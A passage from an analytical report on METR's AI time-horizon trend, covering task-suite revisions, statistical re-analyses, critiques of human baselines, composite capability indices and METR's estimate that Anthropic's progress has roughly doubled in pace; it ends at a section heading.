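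METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks that would have prevented this. The 131-day figure is barely inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas most of TH1.1 is the same as TH1. A change this large from a partial revision suggests that the choice of tasks strongly affects the measured recent rate.

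The choice of starting year matters even more. Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 320 minutes, was about five doublings short of a working month. Depending on the starting year, the doubling time is 196 or 89 days, so five doublings would take 2.7 or 1.2 years.

The revision was meant to improve measurement at the top of the range, and it partly did. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 21 hours to 12. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 in TH1, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The intervals don't account for errors in task length, so they narrowed even though the share of long tasks with measured times fell from 43% to 16%.

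### Saturation in spring 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model too capable for the new suite to measure well. Its horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at one doubling every 196 days.

The width comes from a shortage of tasks that the model usually fails. METR needs these, as well as tasks the model usually completes, to locate the point where it succeeds half the time. With the slope from the worked example, success falls to 20% on tasks five times as long as the horizon. For a 12-hour horizon, these would be 60-hour tasks, but TH1.1 has none longer than 30 hours. The lower half of the curve, unlike the upper half, is therefore mostly a guess based on the assumed shape. For this reason, Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, and added that the longest tasks were the most likely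 to have guessed lengths.

A few tasks can change the result substantially. About 15% of the task suite is public, and METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks in case some models had seen them in training. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the drop came from four RE-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on them between 0% and 50% of the time, while its successor succeeded every time on three and 86% of the time on the fourth. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR judged the scores legitimate because the model is especially good at optimisation problems like these. Leaving out these four legitimate successes would still have lowered the model's estimated time horizon by more than four hours.

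In March METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. Other reasonable curve shapes would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. These changes are small compared with the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, but nearly all of them lower the latest points more than the early ones, which would make the trend less steep.

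METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 suite. The suite could still show that a model's horizon exceeded 16 hours, but not by how much. The series also became less complete around this time, because some models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out without a published horizon.

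The most recent points in the trend are therefore the least certain. In a straight-line fit, points at the ends of the period have the most influence on the slope, and a line that starts in 2024 has few other points to offset them. The estimates for 2019 to 2025 are about as reliable as before. Evidence that progress sped up again in 2026 required longer tasks.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from those longer tasks, which are part of the new TH2 suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It also reports, citing the news site The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

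A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, whereas seven months means slightly more than threefold. The shorter doubling time is about 110 days, which falls between the TH1.1 estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The faster recent rate therefore held up when METR moved to harder tasks. This matters because it was no longer possible to tell from TH1.1 whether the acceleration was real or an artefact of its few long tasks.

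Most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, as Faisal notes. This is because a single timed attempt at a 40-hour task costs a week of a professional's pay, and many attempts fail, so a suite of such tasks with several successful baselines each would be very expensive.

METR checked its time estimates for the TH1.1 tasks that also had timed attempts, and found that 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. A task that METR lists at 40 hours could therefore well take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours.

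Such errors would distort the doubling time if researchers overestimated the longest tasks in particular. Suppose that tasks listed at 40 hours really take 20, while the shorter tasks have the right lengths. The latest models' time horizons would halve, and earlier models' would stay the same. Over one year, 3.3 doublings would become 2.3, and the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to just over five. That would still be faster than the long-run trend, so only a larger error, or one that grew over several years of data, would remove the acceleration altogether.

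"A working week" is therefore a much less certain measurement than the 59 minutes measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though both are plotted on the same kind of chart. It also covers only work whose answers can be checked.

### Whether other kinds of work show the same trend

METR's headline time horizon combines software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and cybersecurity has contributed to the main trend from the start. Kwa and colleagues noticed especially large gains over GPT-4 in training machine-learning models, in working out what a compiled program does without its source code, and in "capture the flag" exercises, where the agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

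The paper tested the trend on one outside benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from large open-source projects. The benchmark's annotators had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. The horizons again grew exponentially, but doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

Kwa and colleagues attribute this difference to the annotators underestimating the easiest problems by more than the hard ones, relative to the times of METR's contractors. If a problem takes a contractor 20 minutes and the annotators list it at 5, the measured horizon of a weak model that can just about solve it is too short by two doublings. A strong model's horizon is less affected because it depends on harder problems with more accurate times. The trend line therefore starts too low and rises too fast. Overestimating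 the longest tasks in TH2 is the same kind of error at the other end of the scale.

In July 2025 METR extended the comparison to other fields and found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons. It expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. These results support the idea that rapid growth is common across domains, but they rule out using the software horizon as a general measure of what AI can do.

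How much this gap matters to a forecast depends on whether time horizons in the lagging fields are growing at the same rate as in software. If they are, those fields trail software by a fixed delay. For visual computer use, the gap Thomas Kwa reported would mean a delay of three to four years at a seven-month doubling time. If the time horizon for computer use kept doubling every seven months while the one for software doubled every 3.6 months, the ratio between them would grow by a factor of about three each year.

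## Statistical re-analysis: how much a short series can support

METR's time-horizon chart draws on thousands of task attempts, but its trend line is fitted to a couple of dozen models at most. Outside statisticians and METR's own staff have re-analysed the data to find out how much such a short series can support. Nearly all of them find exponential growth so far. Their estimates of the latest models' horizons differ widely, and it isn't possible to tell from the data whether the curve is bending.

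### Few independent observations

Eight runs of an agent on one task give much less information than eight separate tests, because an agent that fails a task once will usually fail it again. Nguyen and Fithian checked how often all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result. This would happen about 60% of the time if the runs were independent, but it happened 83% of the time. Similar tasks also tend to have similar results, so Nguyen and Fithian use the 79 task families, rather than the 228 tasks, as the unit for their error bars.

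The models aren't independent of each other either, because they come from a few companies that share many methods. Newsroom America reports, for example, that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and maths, where a program can check the answers. If one new method improved every model after a certain date, the later points are closer to a single observation of how much that method helped than to a dozen observations of a law. Testing more models from the same period wouldn't show when the next such method will arrive.

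Thomas Kwa's note for METR, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, puts the usual measurement error in a single horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. An error of one doubling either way matters little for a slope measured over ten doublings, but it matters a lot for detecting a change of slope.

Suppose an analyst has three models, from the start, middle and end of a period, and wants to know whether progress sped up. The speed-up is the number of doublings in the second half minus the number in the first. With y for the base-2 logarithm of each horizon, this is:

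(y₃ − y₂) − (y₂ − y₁) = y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁

If the errors are independent, the variance of this quantity is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 times that of a single measurement. An error of one doubling in each measurement therefore becomes an error of √6, or about 2.4, doublings in this quantity. A steady trend with four doublings in each half could easily look like three followed by five, or five followed by three.

This simple case is somewhat too pessimistic. Adding models in between reduces the error, and Kwa notes that comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the individual horizon estimates, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. But the comparisons are still imprecise. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is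 clearly more capable.

Fitting the trend only to frontier models adds a small bias, because a model is more likely to qualify if its measurement happens to be too high. When a 95% interval spans a factor of two either way, the standard deviation is about half a doubling. The higher-scoring of two equally good models will then be measured 0.3 doublings too high on average, and the highest-scoring of five 0.6 doublings too high. If the number of contenders grew from two to five over the period, selection would add 0.3 doublings to the total measured growth. That addition is negligible over six years but not over one. The bias would be smaller if the models shared some of their measurement error.

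The analyst also picks the start date. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. The apparent acceleration from 210 to 135 days adds only 0.6 doublings between the start of 2025 and the post's publication on 20 August (1.7 instead of 1.1), which is less than the usual error in one model's horizon.

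Random variation makes some stretches of any series look steeper than others. If an analyst chooses where to start a new trend line by looking for a change in slope on the chart, the usual confidence interval doesn't account for that search. The first sign of faster progress in 2024 rested on only six data points, too few to confirm it, and *METR Time Horizons* calls it "pretty speculative". The faster trend has since held up on later models and on harder tasks.

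### How long an S-curve looks exponential

Many forecasters worry that exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve. The standard S-curve is the logistic:

x(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/D))

Here K is the ceiling, m is the time at which x reaches half of it, and D is the doubling time at the start. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, so the curve is almost the same as the exponential K · 2^((t − m)/D). Dividing the S-curve by this exponential gives 1 − s, where s = x/K is the share of the ceiling that x has reached. The S-curve is therefore −log₂(1 − s) doublings below the exponential, and its current doubling time is D/(1 − s).

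| Share of ceiling | Doublings below the exponential | Ratio of exponential to S-curve | Current doubling time if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 1.1 | 7.8 months |
| 25% | 0.42 | 1.3 | 9.3 months |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2 | 14 months |
| 75% | 2.0 | 4 | 28 months |
| 90% | 3.3 | 10 | 70 months |

At 10% of the ceiling, the S-curve is 0.15 doublings below the exponential, too little to detect when a single horizon estimate can be off by a doubling or more. At 50%, growth has slowed to half its original rate, but the latest model is only one doubling below the exponential, which is about the edge of its confidence interval.

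In practice the bend is even harder to see, because the analyst doesn't know the matching exponential. A line fitted to the same data tilts towards the lower recent points and absorbs part of the shortfall. Several models in a row below the line would be better evidence than one, but they take time to arrive, and going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes only log₂ 9, or about 3.2, of the original doubling times. That is 22 months if D is seven months, and less than a year if D is 3.6 months.

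A straight line so far is poor evidence against a ceiling that would start to slow growth within a year or two, though none of this makes such a ceiling likely.

### Four curves through the same data

Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) tests how well METR's data can distinguish between trend shapes. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from who got what right. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. A task's expected difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

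Moss then fitted four curves to ability over time:

- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon
- a quadratic, which means that growth speeds up
- a power law, which can speed up or slow down
- an S-curve with a ceiling on ability

All four curves fitted the TH1.1 results about equally well and scored similarly at predicting results left out of the fit. But the straight line and the quadratic reach a one-month horizon ten months apart on average, and the S-curve almost never reaches it. Horizons of about a working week, reported since then, rule out the lowest ceilings but don't show which shape is correct.

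Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimated date stayed close to Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power-law fit gave some evidence against slowing growth, but only among power-law curves. The straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

Kwa replied in the comments that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier trend. He guessed that a straight line or a power law with slightly increasing growth would fit best. Moss refitted the curves to the combined data and found that the differences in fit were just as small. No single smooth curve closely followed the kink where the newer data begin. A longer record helps only if the same process produced all of it, and the kink is a reason to doubt that.

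The post led to a second dispute, about the 80% horizon. Consider a model with an 80% chance of success on an hour-long task of average difficulty. Suppose half of hour-long tasks are much easier than average, and the model succeeds on 99% of them, while the other half are much harder, and it succeeds on 17%. Its chance of success on a randomly chosen hour-long task is 58%. Moss calls the 80% figure the "typical" success rate and the 58% figure the "marginal" rate. The two kinds of rate lead to the same 50% horizon but very different 80% horizons.

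Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5 minutes for the latest model in the original analysis, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss first argued that METR had overstated the 80% horizon by computing something like the typical rate. Kwa and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's curve is closer to the marginal rate because it pools all tasks of a given length. Moss then withdrew that part of the criticism.

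Barry's own item-response model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Barry thought the difference from Moss came from tasks that nobody had timed. The lengths of these tasks are rough guesses, and Moss's model treats errors in the guesses as real differences in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. Two statisticians using similar methods and much the same data thus disagreed by more than a factor of ten, so the published 80% figures are weak evidence of what a model can do reliably.

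### From human time to AI difficulty

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 to fit a spline, a flexible curve that relates difficulty to human time. They required only that longer tasks not be easier on average.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

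Part of the reason may be that people spend much of their time on short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that these activities took up between 25% and 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. They add minutes to a task without making it harder for an AI.

Nguyen and Fithian tested two versions of their method against a simpler one, which assumes the straight line and gives every AI system the same slope. They fitted each to four-fifths of the task families and scored its predictions on the rest, using 12 combinations of scoring rules and weightings. Both versions did better than the simpler method on all 12. Much of the gain came from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest ones the methods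 gave nearly the same curves.

The faster recent trend starts with GPT-4, whose horizon of about four minutes is in the flat region, where a slight difference in ability corresponds to a large difference in horizon. A line that starts in 2023 is therefore anchored where the scale is least informative. For some models in this region, the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

The re-analysis supported the overall trend. The item-response version gives each AI system a single ability score that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR's chart may in effect be measuring this ability, and they don't dispute the exponential growth. The straight line on the chart is therefore evidence of steady improvement on these tasks, though the labels in minutes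 and hours are less dependable than the line.

### Modelling choices and noisy task lengths

In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry measured how much each of METR's modelling choices affected the results. Most alternatives give recent models shorter 50% horizons, partly because of the shape of METR's logistic curve. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even these. When a model succeeds on 90% of a group of tasks where the curve predicted 99.9%, the fit can account for the failures only by making the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon increases.

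Barry recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons after changing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The altered record was strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. A sound measure of ability should not fall when the record improves. The effect was large only for this model, which was closest to the limit of the suite. Giving all models the same slope predicted left-out tasks best, which suggests that the data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each model.

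Barry was least certain about errors in the task lengths. About 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length, and researchers' guesses were less accurate. Errors in the longest tasks don't simply average out, since more of these tasks are overestimated than underestimated. A task can rank among the longest either because it is long or because someone overestimated it.

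Barry estimated the effect with simulation and extrapolation, a method that adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how much the horizon rises, and extrapolates back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. After the correction, four versions of the success curve that had disagreed by several hours gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Barry warned against relying on these numbers because the method extrapolates beyond the data. The true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. A cruder check, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

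The noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would also make the recent trend less steep. A 36% reduction is 0.65 doublings. At one doubling every 89 days, two years contain 8.2 doublings, and subtracting 0.65 from that total raises the doubling time to 97 days. The trend would still be much faster than the long-run trend, which has a doubling time of 196 days.

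ErnestScribbler's robustness check included failed human attempts. If someone gives up on a task after five hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. Including these attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa explains that METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Barry's correction for noise moves the latest horizons in the opposite direction, so a critic who applies only one of the two corrections can make the published figure look too high or too low.

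Random errors in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. If the people METR recruited all happened to be faster than average, or all slower, by the typical difference between individuals, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time would still change by less than 10%.

### Objections to the baselines and the tasks

Some critics think the data are too poor for any re-analysis to help. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin argued that the graph "cannot be saved" and that researchers should look elsewhere for better information. Much of the criticism concerns the human baselines. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work. Each task averaged about three successful attempts.

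The bonuses only partly offset this. Each person who completed a task received half the hourly rate times the average time taken, and the fastest received an extra bonus of the full rate times the average. If three people complete a task in two hours on average, at $80 an hour, the bonus for being fastest is $160, which is worth about $53 to someone with a one-in-three chance of getting it. Working an extra hour earns $80. Witkin's point therefore holds on a narrow calculation, but that calculation leaves out the other paid work people could do in the extra hour.

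Witkin accepts that a uniform error would leave the trend unaffected, but denies that the errors are uniform. Specialists might be only slightly faster than METR's recruits on very short tasks and many times faster on long ones. Replacing the recruits with specialists would then shorten the longest task times most and lengthen the doubling time. ErnestScribbler raises the opposite possibility, that stronger people worked on the harder tasks. In that case the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and real progress was faster than the measured trend. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

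Kwa concedes that top engineers would be faster than METR's recruits, and that different conventions for the baselines could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Using the arithmetic mean of successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. Kwa replies that METR applied its conventions consistently and aimed to estimate the long-run slope, not the exact horizon of any model. Claude Opus 4.5's published horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at the time, but Kwa wrote of having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

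Witkin also argued that models may have seen many of the answers in training. Of the 35 HCAST task families that Witkin could identify in the original suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. Barry later found public solutions for a smaller share of the HCAST tasks in TH1.1, 28 of 157. If memorised answers explained the trend, removing the public tasks should have lowered the horizons consistently. When Barry removed them, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 dropped sharply, but the other changes were small and went in both directions.

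Training could still raise models' scores on the private tasks after the public ones are removed. In a December 2025 post, *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 pointed out that the topic of every task is public, so a company could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without intending to influence the benchmark. shash42 also noted that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons for much of 2025.

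Fourteen tasks over two doublings of task length is seven per doubling. If a model's success curve keeps its shape, completing one more of these tasks raises its horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. Completing two more raises it by 22%. Differences of this size between competing models made news in 2025, but Kwa thinks there is little reason to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. In a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, a reader who had plotted the data reported that human time roughly tracked difficulty for AI, but that the success rate on tasks of two to four hours was zero. Such a result is unsurprising with so few tasks in each range.

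The post's other complaint was that a time horizon may add little to a plain percentage score. This has some merit, because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, so a steady rise in the number of tasks a model can do becomes exponential growth when converted into hours. The conversion makes the score easier to understand but doesn't add independent evidence.

METR's choice of tasks could also make progress look faster than it is. Kwa says that, like most benchmark developers, METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. If developers are good at guessing what will soon become possible, they will tend to leave out work that stays difficult for longer. Re-weighting the existing tasks can't correct for the ones that were left out.

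These objections are a good reason not to take "five hours" literally, but Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph is useless. A reader commenting on the article at Transformer sensibly replied that the graph clearly contains some signal, and that critics should predict where it will fail to generalise. The growth also shows up in other fields, although METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that many of those benchmarks have weaker data and that each individual result is noisy.

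### Why the slope holds up

The slope is robust mainly because the task lengths cover a wide range. According to Kwa, they differ by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, a model that went from one end of the range to the other would have gained 12.3 doublings instead of 13.3. The estimated doubling time would then be 8% too short. Correcting a twofold overestimate of a single model's horizon, by contrast, would halve that horizon.

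The same argument is weaker over a short period, when the horizon passes through only part of the range. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that errors in the longer tasks, most of which are untimed, could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The long-run doubling time of six to seven months is therefore better established than any figure for the past two years. Kwa and colleagues were cautious even about the long-run rate when they announced their results, putting it at one to four doublings a year.

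The slope also depends on the definition of the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the human baseliners, rather than using a fixed 50% threshold. On METR's data, this horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so as a model's curve approaches theirs, the crossing point moves very quickly toward longer tasks. The resulting horizon can be absurd, as in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. In the discussion there, a defender of the measure accepted that individual horizons are quite sensitive to the human baselines. METR's doubling time is robust for METR's definition, but other reasonable definitions of progress can give much shorter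 doubling times.

The data don't show how difficulty changes beyond the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship between human time and difficulty should continue past 30 hours. With another flat stretch like the one from 2 to 30 minutes, the horizon could grow 15-fold with little improvement in ability, while a steep stretch could stall it even as models keep getting better. Either would look like a change in the pace of AI progress, although it would come from how task difficulty rises with human time.

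Finding out requires longer tasks with measured human times. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Barry's figures for the variation between people imply that, even if every attempt succeeded, about one in five of the task lengths would be off by more than a factor of two.

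## Composite scores and training loss: do other measures agree

If AI models are improving as steadily as the time-horizon chart suggests, other measures should show it too. Composite scores combine many benchmarks into one number. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so it doesn't depend on benchmarks. Both show sustained improvement since 2022, but they differ on when progress sped up and by how much.

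### How a composite score works

A benchmark is informative for only part of its life. At first every model scores near zero on it, and a year or two later the best ones score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many such benchmarks into one long scale. Like Moss's re-analysis of the time-horizon data, it uses item-response theory, but with whole benchmarks in the role of exam questions. Its basic equation is:

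score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the index means finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the recorded scores at once.

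An invented example with two benchmarks, both with α = 1, shows how the joining works:

| Model | Capability | Old benchmark (difficulty 0) | New benchmark (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 27% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| C | 5 | 99% | 88% |

The old benchmark hardly separates B from C, and A scores close to zero on the new one. But B has an informative score on both, so the fit can place C six units above A even though neither benchmark measures both models well.

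The equation uses only the difference between C and D. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every α. Epoch AI can therefore choose any zero and unit for the scale. It once put GPT-5 at 2.7 and now puts it at 150, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. GPT-5 is 20 points ahead, but calling it 15% more capable would be meaningless because the zero is arbitrary.

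*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out that a straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. On METR's logistic curve, a fixed gain in ability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. So the gently rising line on the ECI chart and the steep curve on the time-horizon chart can describe the same progress.

METR now has its own composite, the METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues describe in their November 2026 report on METR's evaluations of public models. It gives forecasters a second index alongside Epoch AI's ECI. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that neither index changed pace in early 2026. Their agreement is stronger evidence the fewer tests they share.

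### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off, used it to predict the following six months, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the test.

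Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 on every measure except WeirdML V2. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves with gradual acceleration predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI did not settle on a precise growth rate.

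For the ECI alone, Epoch AI found that the slope of the frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024–present), the blogger nostalgebraist starts from this result in a dispute about what happened next.

More frequent releases can make progress look faster on a chart, because each new record gets its own point. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing a line between successive records and scoring the curves day by day, and its conclusions held.

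WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures did accelerate, but they mostly cover programming and maths and may all reflect the same gains from reinforcement learning. They are weak evidence about work that can't be graded automatically.

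### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models. In 2026 it gave METR access to these scores (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*). METR's work took eleven weeks between August and October and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

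Anthropic told METR that it redacted most of the key evidence because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Its report lists the important kinds of evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but not the evidence that METR weighed most heavily.

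On the AECI, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

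The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and make part of the acceleration an artefact, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The result also depends on where the break goes. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports two estimates that Anthropic made when it announced the model in April 2026. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The slope after the later break reflects little except the jump to Mythos Preview, which scored about 8 points higher than a model released two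 months earlier.

A one-off jump and a lasting change of slope lead to very different forecasts. An 8-point jump equals about six months of progress at the old rate, and a company gains it only once. If the old slope resumed after the jump, the score two years later would be 39 points higher than before the jump. If the score instead rose at 28.8 points a year, it would be 58 points higher after two years, and the gap between the two forecasts would keep growing.

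Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but argues that the internal models rule it out. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also rejects a jump without a change of slope. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. On that reading, progress did accelerate, but by less than METR's estimate for most of 2026.

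| Analysis | Speed-up in slope |
|---|---|
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, range over analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

Every row shows some acceleration, but the evidence for a factor close to two is much weaker because it comes from about a year of one company's models.

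METR also guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Its reasons for attributing so much to AI are redacted, as Cotra notes. Some of the staff METR quoted gave other explanations. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers mentioned hiring, and another preferred a non-AI factor whose name Anthropic removed. The 80% figure is METR's judgement after seeing much more than the public has, and outsiders cannot check it.

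### One speed-up per company

nostalgebraist thinks the acceleration may have a more ordinary cause. When one looks at each company separately, the 2024 break in the ECI belongs to OpenAI. Its models sped up, overtook the others and dominated the frontier for a while, so that the frontier's trend and OpenAI's trend were nearly the same. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024. They have one in late 2025, visible even in the public ECI, and it looks much like OpenAI's: a sudden doubling of the slope, with a roughly straight line on either side.

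If AI-assisted research had doubled the rate of progress again after the 2024 doubling, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did originally. It isn't, because each company has had only one doubling. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's break may be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year or so later than at OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

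This fits METR's lower figure for all developers, 1.4 rather than 1.9. If other companies sped up before October 2025, including their models would make a break at that date look smaller. But METR's claim is mainly about the present. Reinforcement learning could have started Anthropic's acceleration while AI assistance now sustains it, which is consistent with METR's account of late 2025.

The explanations lead to different forecasts. If nostalgebraist is right, a company that has had its doubling should continue along the new straight line until someone finds another method of similar value. If AI assistance is the main cause, better models should speed up research further, and the line should bend upwards again. A year of data from one company is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

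### OpenAI's loss record

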